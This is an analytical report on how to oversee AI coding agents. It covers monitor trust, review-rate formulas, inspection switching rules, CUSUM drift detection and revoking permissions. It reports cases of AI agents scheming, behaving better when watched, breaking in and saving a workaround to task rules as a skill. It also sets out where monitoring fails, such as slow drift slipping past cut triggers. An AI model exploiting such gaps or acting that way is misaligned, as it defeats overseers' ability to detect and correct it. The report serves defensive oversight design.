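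Such tests have two limits. First, thezvi notes that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, so its behavior in tests may differ from its behavior at work. A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the *Gram* research, observes that awareness of being tested sometimes made the models safer and sometimes less safe. Second, as Shajari describes, a test of Argon remains valid after Google releases the next Gemini but may not apply to the new model. The same commenter notes that Gemini 3.1 had shown more scheming-related reasoning than versions 3.0 and 2.5, so an assessment of either earlier version would have been a poor guide to 3.1.

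Limited ability is a more reliable reason to trust a monitor. Google DeepMind's plan for protecting itself from its own agents includes a less sophisticated but trusted model as a monitor, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). If a model is too weak to plan and conceal sabotage, a change in its aims matters less. The operator can also keep an old model as the monitor while the agents move to newer ones, so that no shared update can change both. Argon wouldn't qualify, because in the safety report that thezvi quotes, Google can't rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching a threshold for the ability to undermine or evade human oversight.

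A weak monitor catches less misbehavior, and it misses more with each new generation of agents. Kim and colleagues also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A weak monitor would similarly raise false alarms about good work it doesn't understand, and people who follow up too many false alarms stop reading them carefully. Choosing a weak monitor also doesn't protect against the monitor simply getting worse at its job after someone edits its instructions.

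Independent checks are the only one of these grounds that supplies new evidence after a change. Suppose the company plants 20 known harmful actions among the monitor's work each week. A monitor that has begun to clear everything would miss all 20 in the first week. A drop in the catch rate from 80% to 50% is harder to detect, but if the company investigates whenever the monitor misses eight or more, it will investigate in about 87% of weeks after such a drop, and in only about 3% of weeks if the rate is still 80%. The random sample of real cleared actions would take far longer to reveal the same problems, but it contains nothing artificial for the monitor to recognize.

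The check has to come from somewhere the monitor doesn't control. Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent partly controls its own privileges when it produces the evidence that earns it more authority. A monitor's weekly count of alarms is this kind of evidence, and so is the verdict of a second monitor that runs on the same model.

The company also has to repeat the check when the coding agents change, even if the monitor hasn't. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's error rate separately for each model it judges. The monitor's 80% was measured on actions by one version of the agents. A new version may make different mistakes, including some that the monitor would make too, so the company should plant a fresh set based on the new version's work before relying on the old figure.

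## How much harm reduced monitoring lets through

After the agent changes, the company still reviews its actions at the rate it earned before. The company will learn of the problem only when a reviewer examines a harmful action and recognizes it as harmful. How much harm the agent does before then depends on the review rate, q, and the catch rate, d.

### Harm before the first catch

Reviewers catch a given harmful action with probability qd. Let N be the expected number of harmful actions up to and including the first one they catch. There is always at least one. With probability 1 − qd, reviewers miss it, and the company is back where it started, with another N to expect. So N = 1 + (1 − qd)N, which gives

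N = 1/(qd).

With d = 0.5, the company should expect 2 harmful actions under full review and 40 at a review rate of 5%, a twentyfold increase.

Forty is an average, so the actual number could be higher. The chance that k harmful actions all go unnoticed is (1 − qd)^k. At a 5% review rate, there is about a 28% chance that 50 harmful actions all go unnoticed, and about a 10% chance that 90 do. Under full review, the chance for 50 is less than one in a quadrillion.

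Neither formula includes time, so the expected damage doesn't depend on how quickly the agent does harm. An agent that does harm ten times a week reaches 40 harmful actions in four weeks, while one that does harm once a week takes about nine months. Review delays add to the damage. If reviewers are a week behind, the faster agent takes another ten harmful actions before they reach the one they recognize. If they instead check actions before the agent carries them out, they prevent the one they catch, and 39 get through.

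### The best review rate

Reviewing everything would keep the harm low, but the company pays for every review. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action and h the cost of one harmful action. Reviews then cost cq per action on average. Each action also carries a chance λ that the agent becomes misaligned, after which it takes 1/(qd) harmful actions before reviewers catch one and the company stops it. The total is

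cost per action = cq + λh/(qd).

Raising q increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, c − λh/(q²d), equals zero, so the best review rate is

q* = √(λh/(cd)).

If this is more than 1, the company should review everything. Otherwise, the two terms are equal at q*, so the company spends as much on reviews as it expects to lose from harm.

Suppose λ is one in a million per action, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week has about a 5% chance of becoming misaligned within a year. Suppose also that a harmful action costs $10,000 and a review costs $2. With these invented figures, the best review rate is √0.01, or 10%. The table shows the weekly cost at several review rates.

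| Review rate | Cost of reviews | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 | $20 | $2,020 |
| 20% | $400 | $100 | $500 |
| 10% | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 5% | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| 1% | $20 | $2,000 | $2,020 |

On these figures, the company's 5% review rate is too low, but it costs only $100 a week more than the best rate. Small errors in the rate add little because the total cost changes slowly near its lowest point. Reviewing everything costs as much in total as reviewing 1%.

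### What the clean record changes

The agent's good record justifies less review only if it lowers the company's estimate of λ. The record isn't in the formula, it doesn't make reviews cheaper or better at catching harmful actions, and it doesn't reduce the damage those actions would do.

With the same figures, full review is best if λ is at least one in 10,000, and a 5% review rate is best if λ is one in four million. By moving from full review to 5%, the company acted as if its estimate of λ had fallen at least 400-fold. The agent's clean record doesn't justify so large a drop. If the agent were equally likely to change at every action, 26,000 clean actions would put the upper bound on λ at about one in 8,700, at which full review is still best. Laplace's rule gives a single estimate of about one in 26,000, for which the best rate is 62%. To justify 5%, the company needs other evidence,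 such as the developer's tests of its updates.

This is easy to miss because the record does justify less review when the purpose is to catch an unchanged agent's mistakes. If a review prevents the harm it catches, it saves pdh on average, where p is the chance that the action is harmful. The review is worth its cost only if p is above c/(dh), which is one in 2,500 here. Based on the record, p is below one in 4,300 for an unchanged agent, so by this reasoning the company should stop reviewing, but then it would have no way of learning that the agent had changed.

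*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) analyzes a similar break-even point for people who check an AI's drafts. In one example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile only if at least about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. This rule works well only when the worker knows the current error rate rather than relying on an old one.

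Lijo tested how an AI reviewer behaves when it is given an error rate that is too low. The AI reviewed short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When given the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing.

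Whenever the reviewer checked a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so all the loss came from checking less. The experiment was small and used one model, with the costs written into its instructions. Still, an AI monitor that relies on an agent's old record would have the same problem if the agent later became misaligned.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the company chooses actions for review at random and that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone examines its work. The second assumption is reasonable for a careless agent, but a hostile agent may behave better when it expects a review, in which case 40 is too low.

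It also assumes that every harmful action has the same, independent chance of being recognized. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the harmful actions of one kind of misaligned agent and 10% of another's, and the two kinds are equally likely. Reviewers still recognize 50% on average. But at a review rate of 5%, the first kind takes about 22 harmful actions before reviewers catch one and the second takes 200, for an average of 111.

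Catch rates varied this much in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The agent's silent defects passed the available tests, and the share that participants found and fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Actions that can be catastrophic or irreversible are a more serious problem, because the formula treats harm as a series of moderate losses that the company can cut short. If a changed agent's first harmful action destroys the company's data and every backup, a later review can't limit the loss. Requiring approval beforehand would stop the action with probability qd, which is 2.5% at a review rate of 5% and 50% under full review.

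For one such action, the expected cost per ordinary action is cq + λh(1 − qd). Because this is linear in q, the company should require approval for everything if λhd is greater than c, and for nothing otherwise. With the other figures unchanged, it should require approval for everything once the loss exceeds $4 million.

For a loss of $100 million, even requiring approval for every action would leave an expected loss of $50,000 a week, because reviewers still miss half of the harmful actions. Expected loss is also a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the company. In that case, it makes more sense to remove the agent's ability to take the action than to adjust the review rate.

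The company might find that only 20 of the week's 1,000 actions could do such damage. It could examine those closely and sample the rest. Anthropic similarly advises users of its automated check to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This approach depends on knowing in advance which actions are dangerous.

### Catch rates when faults are rare

The calculations so far keep the catch rate at 50%. But people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and reviewers of an agent with a clean record rarely see any.

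Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched displays for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The settings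 differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same effect when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to decide that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Expertise made no significant difference. The published studies may exaggerate the effect, since smaller ones tended to report larger shifts. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers of AI agents get that feedback.

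A related problem is *automation complacency*, monitoring a reliable system too little to notice when it fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes close to the case of an agent that becomes misaligned later. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much those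 suggestions added to the effect of a wrong one.

Newer studies of people reviewing AI agents give less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. But overall, participants did no better on silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before.

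In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated personal assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who saw one dangerous command per session, blocked 13.6%. The people and tasks also differed, so the rarity of dangerous commands may explain only part of the gap.

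Even when errors are more common, reviewers can miss most of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

A catch rate of 50% may therefore be optimistic, so the next table repeats the calculation for lower rates. It includes 13.6%, the testers' overall catch rate, and 5%, roughly their rate after fifty or more requests.

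| Catch rate | Harmful actions up to the first catch, at 5% review | Chance that 50 go unnoticed, at 5% review | Best review rate | Weekly cost at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 28% | 10% | $400 |
| 30% | 67 | 47% | 13% | $516 |
| 13.6% | 147 | 71% | 19% | $767 |
| 5% | 400 | 88% | 32% | $1,265 |

The company may be able to improve the catch rate without reviewing more. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added trials with known targets to a search task and told people afterwards that those trials had contained a target. People then found more of the real targets, but the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. A company that plants harmful actions to test its reviewers might therefore also make them more alert, but it has to guess what a misaligned version of its agent would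 do.

A clearer display may not be enough to make human monitoring accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy.

### The case for less review

If λ is one in a million, the agent has about a 95% chance of staying well behaved for the whole year. If it does, full review would cost $104,000 and catch no misalignment, while reviewing 10% would cost $10,400. Many operators still have people intervene often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

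Two dollars may also be too little for a good review. In Yan's study, approving 18 actions took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At $100 an hour, 10.8 minutes costs $18. If a 50% catch rate requires an $18 review, the best review rate falls to about 3%, and the company's 5% is more than enough.

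At the best review rate, the total cost per action is 2√(λhc/d), which depends on the ratio of review cost c to catch rate d. Doubling the time spent on each review doubles c, so it lowers the total cost only if it more than doubles d.

Review also delays work. Lijo tested a pipeline in which a small model wrote briefs and a larger one reviewed them. The reviewer checked every figure in 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. The pipeline cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs alone. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check submit about 25% more pull requests, although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

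The argument is stronger if reviewers tire. Suppose they recognize 17% of harmful actions when they examine 50 actions a week but only 5% when they examine 1,000, matching the paid testers' rates early and late in a session. Moving from 5% review to full review would then reduce the expected number of harmful actions from 118 to 20, so the company would pay twenty times as much for a sixfold reduction.

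An automated check avoids much of this cost. Under the formula, the company should check every action if a check costs about one cent or less, given the 89% catch rate Anthropic measured. People could then use their limited attention to review a sample and test the automated check.

### When to inspect

An overseer who knows the best review rate still has to decide when to inspect. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied this question for a regulator and a firm whose quality can change at any time. The firm cares about its reputation and can work to keep its quality high. Each inspection costs money and reveals the firm's quality exactly.

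If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, it should inspect on a fixed schedule, because there is little to learn immediately after an inspection. If it mainly wants to stop the firm from slacking, it should inspect at random, at a constant rate, so that the firm never knows it is safe from inspection. When both goals matter, the best policy can combine the two approaches. Each inspection is followed by a fixed period without inspections. The regulator may inspect when that period ends, and if it doesn't, it switches to random inspections.

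For an AI agent, the fixed schedule corresponds to periodic full audits, and the random inspections correspond to sampling its actions. Audits suit a careless agent, which doesn't adjust its behavior to them, but random sampling is safer against a hostile agent that might adjust. The company has a reason to do both because it doesn't know which kind of agent it might get. The comparison is loose because an AI agent may not care about its reputation and no current audit reveals its aims exactly.

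In the model, the length of the holiday can depend on the result of the last inspection but not on how many inspections the firm has passed, so a firm that has passed ten in a row gets the same holiday as one that has just passed its first. Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator already knows how readily quality changes. A regulator still learning this could reasonably lengthen the holidays as clean results accumulate, just as the company could lower its review rate if it had evidence that its agent rarely changes.

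## Withdrawing trust when behavior changes

The best review rate depends on how likely the agent is to change, which the company can't estimate well. Revocation, which means withdrawing relaxed oversight because of evidence about the agent, makes the company depend less on that estimate. The company monitors the agent lightly while reviewers find nothing wrong and tightens control when they find a problem, an approach factories have used since the 1940s.

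### Rules from factory inspection

In 1943, Harold Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items. At the first defect, return to step 1.

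Suppose each item has the same chance p of being defective, independently of the others. In the long run, the average fraction inspected is

F = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that i items in a row are clean. If defects are very rare, this chance is close to 1 and F is close to f. If defects are common, inspectors rarely see i clean items in a row, so they keep inspecting nearly everything.

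For the coding agent, let f be 5% and i be 1,000 consequential actions, or one week's worth. If reviewers recognize only half of the harmful actions, they respond as if p were half as large.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Average share reviewed if reviewers recognize all harm | Average share reviewed if they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 8.0% |
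| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 89% |

Dodge's plan, with these settings, also keeps defects from averaging more than about 0.15% of the items that reach customers, however bad the process is, because a worse process causes more inspection. But this guarantee assumes that inspectors recognize every defect in the items they examine and replace each defective item with a good one. The company's reviewers would miss half of the harmful actions even under full review, so returning to full review isn't enough if the agent may be misaligned. The company should also take away the agent's dangerous permissions, or pause it while someone investigates.

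The guarantee also depends on p staying constant, but p changes when an agent becomes misaligned. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits defects without this assumption, though the limit is different. Hryniewicz gives the worst case as (1/f − 1)/(i + 1/f), or about 1.9% here, twelve times the original limit. Defects would reach that level only if quality depended on the stage of inspection, as if an "evil demon" were running the factory. Critics consider that hardly realistic for a production line, but it is less far-fetched for a hostile agent.

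The international standard for inspecting goods in batches, or lots, changes the intensity of inspection in smaller steps. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) has normal, tightened and reduced inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* lists the conditions for moving between them:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail |
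| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails |
| Tightened to no further acceptance by sampling | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |

In the switching score described in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, each accepted lot adds two points and a failure resets the score to zero under the strictest plans, which allow at most one defect per sample. A producer needs 30 points, or 15 accepted lots in a row, to earn reduced inspection, and loses it with one failure. The paper warns that customers lose the protection if they don't follow the switching rules.

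Two other conditions matter for AI agents. According to Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, reduced inspection also ends when production becomes irregular, even if no lot has failed. ISO requires inspectors to apply the scheme to each production process separately. An operator who copied the ISO rule would probably have to treat a new model as a new process, starting with a switching score of zero.

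### Adding up weak evidence

If a reviewer catches the coding agent deleting a backup without permission, the company can act on that one finding. Most signs of change are weaker. Suppose reviewers normally find a minor problem, such as an ignored instruction, in 2% of the actions they examine. A few more problems than usual could be due to chance or could be the start of worse behavior.

An operator can use *cumulative-sum change detection* (CUSUM), which goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954, to decide when to investigate a possible change in an agent's behavior. The operator keeps a running total, adding to it when a result looks more like the work of a changed agent and subtracting when it looks more like the work of the old one. The operator resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and investigates if it reaches a threshold.

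Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the rate of minor problems from 2% to 6%. A problem is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds the logarithm of 3, about 1.10, to the score. A clean action is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one subtracts 0.042. With a threshold of 4, four problems among 13 consecutive examined actions would set off the alarm. By a standard approximation, the company would detect the rise after examining about 130 actions, and an unchanged agent would cause a false alarm about once every 3,900 examined actions. Raising the threshold would make false alarms rarer and detection slower.

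The reset keeps a good record from delaying the alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper about radio signals, explains that a total below zero when the change happens takes time to rise back. Without resets, the company's total after 26,000 examined actions would be around −490. Once the problem rate rose to 6%, the total would take another 18,000 examined actions just to return to zero, which is seven years at 50 reviews a week.

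JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* (2025) recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift, but the chart still has to suit the size of the change. If the agent's problem rate rose only to 3%, the total in this example would tend to fall, and only a chance cluster of problems would set off an alarm.

Language models are harder to monitor this way than machines. Classical methods need a known pattern of normal behavior, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes as impractical for the free-form text that generative AI takes in and produces. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers set up a CUSUM detector on one model and applied it unchanged to two others. It caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one and 1 of 18 on the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but also flagged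 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that hadn't drifted. In ordinary conversations, the decline began with the first turn, so there was no period of normal behavior to use as a baseline.

An operator can respond to an alarm without demoting the agent. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses the method to decide when to retire an agent's stored memories. If one bad memory caused the change in behavior, the operator would lose much less by removing it than by withdrawing all the trust the agent has earned.

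### Raise slowly, cut at once

Many promotion schemes deliberately let agents gain authority slowly and lose it quickly. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a rule behaves.

Their rule uses a readiness score, g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R, where T is trust, S is stability and R is risk, each between 0 and 1. Each score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. An agent moves up one level when its score has been at least 0.05 above the top of its current level for three intervals in a row. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval, the agent immediately falls to the level that matches its new score, unless it is already at a lower one. In all other cases, its level stays the same.

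Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 traces of these three quantities, each 100 intervals long. Conditions were stable for the first 40 intervals, poor for the next 20, and then gradually recovered. For comparison, they included a symmetric rule that required three intervals in a row before either raising or lowering an agent's authority. They applied every rule to the same traces and counted how many of the 20 poor intervals an agent spent with more authority than its score supported.

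In the original experiment, the decline happened all at once. They then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals.

| Length of the decline | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the decline was sudden, the asymmetric rule cut authority in the same interval on every trace, while the symmetric rule began two intervals later. The asymmetric rule also restored authority sooner, 10.7 intervals after recovery began instead of 17.1. But 56% of its increases in authority came while the agent's trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% under the symmetric rule.

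When the decline was gradual, the asymmetric rule was hardly better than leaving the level unchanged, and for the two longer declines it was slightly worse. The rule responds to how fast the score falls, not to how low it gets. When the decline took five intervals, only 4 of the 100 traces had a drop large enough to trigger a cut, and with longer declines none did. The figures in the bottom row are lower because a slow decline takes longer to reach the point where the agent has too much authority. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of the score but haven't tested it.

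An operator could run into this problem even if the agent changes suddenly, because averaging the score can make the change look gradual. Suppose the score is an average over the latest 100 actions, and the operator recalculates it after each one. Each new action can then move the score by at most 0.01, so it would never fall by 0.10 in one step.

The rule also makes an agent's authority depend on its history. In an earlier study, which the new paper summarizes, Shihab and colleagues built different histories that ended in identical conditions. For all 50 conditions tested, agents ended up as many as three levels apart. In one example, two agents had the same trust (0.68), stability (0.76) and risk (0.16), but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3. The result shows that an agent's level can be a poor guide to its present condition, but not how often such gaps would arise in practice,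 because they chose the histories to find large differences. An agent that later becomes misaligned could likewise keep a high level, because the rule holds the level steady unless something triggers a cut.

The simulation used synthetic traces, not real agents, and its levels didn't correspond to actual permissions. The comparison between sudden and gradual decline is still useful because it follows directly from the rule. But the simulation also gave the rule an up-to-date score in every interval, whatever the agent's level, and real operators have no such score.

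### Less monitoring, less evidence

The company learns about its agent mainly from reviews, which it cut by 95%. The CUSUM method in the earlier example needs about 130 examined actions to detect a change. Collecting those would take about five working hours under full review and two and a half weeks at a 5% review rate. Reduced monitoring lets the agent do more harm and also delays the evidence that would lead the company to restore full review.

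This gets worse if a clean record keeps earning further reductions. Hryniewicz describes factory inspection plans in which inspectors sample less and less as good results continue. Those plans have a fixed number of levels, so the sampling rate has a minimum. If the company instead halved its review rate after every 13 weeks without a catch, starting from 5%, and a misaligned agent did harm once a week, reviewers would catch an average of only 0.65 harmful actions, however long the agent ran. There is about a 52% chance that they would never catch one.

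If the company never lets its random review rate fall below 5%, the chance that a misaligned agent escapes review forever is zero. This minimum has to apply whatever the agent's record is, since an agent that later becomes misaligned may have an excellent one.

Dodge had a way of choosing such a minimum. The inspector decides how bad a sudden deterioration would have to be to matter, and how many items may pass before someone notices. Adapted for imperfect reviewers, the condition is

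(1 − fdp)^N ≤ α,

where N is the number of actions and α is the acceptable chance of missing the change. Suppose the company wants a 95% chance of catching an agent that does harm in 1% of its actions. With d = 0.5, it needs a review rate of about 60% to do so within one week, 15% within four weeks and 5% within twelve weeks. The company's present rate is therefore a decision to accept up to twelve weeks, and about 120 harmful actions, before it can be reasonably sure of a catch.

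The minimum should be higher for the few actions that could do the most damage, since a 5% sample would skip most of them.

The company could also save up its reviews for occasional deep audits. Examining everything for one week in 20 takes as many reviews as examining 5% all the time. But if the agent takes ten harmful actions a week, the audits find the problem later. The next audit is ten weeks away on average, so about 100 harmful actions happen before it begins, compared with 40 before the first catch under random review. Audits are still worth having because an auditor who reads a week of actions together with the agent's memory and messages can notice a pattern that no single action reveals. That raises the catch rate, which more random reviews wouldn't do.

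If the company keeps complete logs, it can still use the 95% of actions that nobody reviews as evidence. One variant of Dodge's plan, which Hryniewicz attributes to Derman, Johns and Lieberman, divides production into segments and samples one item from each. If that item is defective, inspectors check the whole segment. Similarly, after catching the agent misbehaving, the company could search the agent's logs back to the last thorough audit. Anthropic found the January break-in by one of its models this way, although not until August. Searching the logs limits damage that is still reversible and shows how long the agent has been misbehaving, but somebody has to notice a first sign of misbehavior before the search begins.

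Evidence from outside the agent can supply that first sign even when review is light. A database log shows what the agent deleted, whatever the agent wrote in its summary. Customers complain about missing orders. A comparison with last night's backup shows which files changed. Such sources cover all of the agent's actions with little extra effort, but they reveal only harm that leaves a trace outside the agent, and sometimes only after the damage is done. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a lightweight check of this type, in which software traces every number an agent states back to a tool result. The paper also discusses *probes*, which read a model's internal activity. Some have predicted failure earlier than is possible from observable behavior.

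In a team of agents, a sign of trouble may not show which agent to restrict. The same paper cites tests in which methods for examining a failure afterwards identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step 14.2% of the time. An operator who can't tell may have to restrict the whole team for a while.

### What revocation has to reach

When the company revokes the coding agent's permissions, some of the agent's work may continue. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the obvious ways of stopping an agent aren't enough. Cancelling a task may only send a remote service a request to stop. Ending the agent's process leaves its subagents and scheduled jobs running elsewhere. Cancelling a credential doesn't necessarily cancel other credentials derived from it, or work that a service accepted while the original was valid.

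In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and confirms that its process has ended. All three steps succeed, but another worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

Their solution first retires the agent's authority at its source, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that could still act then blocks requests that depend on the retired authority. Finally, the system accounts for everything already in progress, including messages between services. The block at the service is essential because, in their tests, work scheduled earlier still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, and was rejected only when they added the block. Shajari's authority epochs apply a similar check just before execution.

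Zhu and Wang let a subagent continue if it has separate, still-valid permission that doesn't depend on the retired authority. Cutting off everything the agent ever touched would go too far, since two users may share a subagent and only one may have lost the right to use it.

They also distinguish three outcomes: everything has stopped, something is known to be running, or nobody can tell. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't turn it into success. This distinction matters to an operator because a silent service could still carry out the agent's last request. The method covers only cooperating services that the operator has registered, and the tests used no live services.

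An agent can leave behind saved skills as well as permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a case in which an agent found a way around the rules of its task and saved it as a reusable skill, which later rounds of automatic refinement improved. An operator who revoked that agent's permissions but kept its saved skills could pass the workaround to the next agent.

If the revoked agent was a monitor, the company also has to recheck what it approved. Suppose the monitor in the ten-agent example passed its planted tests last week and failed them this week. It could have approved up to 10,000 actions between those tests, and people have examined only about 500 of them.

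Revoking trust can't undo what an agent has already done. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup and remove bad code from its product, but it can't take back a leaked customer list. Even immediate revocation comes too late to prevent such harm, so a good revocation system doesn't justify letting an agent take irreversible actions on its own.

### False alarms

A revocation rule strict enough to catch an agent whose behavior has changed will sometimes withdraw trust from one whose behavior hasn't. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag one harmless action in 1,000. Under Dodge's plan with the settings above, they would then review an average of 12.5% of a steady agent's actions instead of 5%. At $2 per review, that costs an extra $150 a week. It could be worth paying, but an operator who sees only false alarms may abandon the rule.

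Brown and Rutemiller report in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics* that manufacturers, especially in Japan, made the same complaint, criticizing the switching rules of an American military standard as too severe on acceptable goods. ISO's rules come from the same family of standards. Dodge later softened his own plan. In a version he developed with Mary Torrey, inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second defect soon after the first. That version reacted too slowly when quality suddenly collapsed, so Dodge and Torrey added a check of the next four items after any defect.

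Something similar could work for minor problems with AI agents. After one such finding, the company could examine the agent's next few dozen actions before deciding whether to demote it. For a serious finding, it makes more sense to restrict the agent first and investigate afterwards, since a few hours of lost work usually do less damage than a second harmful action. But Zabolotnii points out that blocking an agent can itself cause harm, for instance by delaying medical care.

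How the agent regains its freedom should depend on what the investigation finds. If the reviewer was wrong, the old record still counts and the company can restore the permissions immediately. If the agent really had changed, any repair produces a new configuration with little record. Hryniewicz describes a plan by Belyaev that makes trust harder to regain, because each defect found during full inspection lengthens the clean run that inspectors require, and full inspection never ends if the defect rate is high enough. The AI overseers in Chen's game also became slower to trust a partner after it had failed, but this was only a habit, and it varied from model to model.

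### Should trust be a score?

In Shihab and colleagues' readiness score, a high trust value can offset a high risk value. Zabolotnii argues that permission to act shouldn't work this way, and proposes that each action pass a set of mandatory gates, such as staying within the agent's permitted scope and having up-to-date evidence. If the action fails any gate, or nobody knows whether it has passed, it doesn't go ahead, however good the agent's other results are.

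Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. Half of the cases contained a violation. The scoring rule added up weighted warnings and refused an action when the total reached a threshold. With weights and a threshold from a vendor's published example, it allowed 56 of the 63 actions that it should have blocked and all 24 that it should have sent to a human. The gates allowed none of these actions, but only after Zabolotnii fixed gaps that the same cases had exposed.

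The gates' advantage disappeared when the scoring rule was given better weights and a much lower threshold. It then made the same decisions as the gates on every case. Zabolotnii proved that when each warning is either on or off, and each can occur alone, the two rules agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. A single warning is then enough to refuse the action, so nothing can offset it. The objection to scoring is therefore an objection to letting a warning be offset, and a score that doesn't allow this is as safe as a set of gates.

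Neither rule can respond to a problem that its detectors miss. Another company's model wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, and this time the gates allowed 35 of 79 violations. Some of these came from flaws in the test or were outside what the detectors were meant to cover. Of the 62 that remained, the gates still allowed 16, and the well-tuned score allowed the same 16.

The objection seems right about permission to act. A long clean record shouldn't outweigh a reviewer's discovery that the agent deleted a backup yesterday. The objection is less convincing about review rates, because the company has to set a rate between the minimum and 100%, and a score can help it decide where reviewers should focus.

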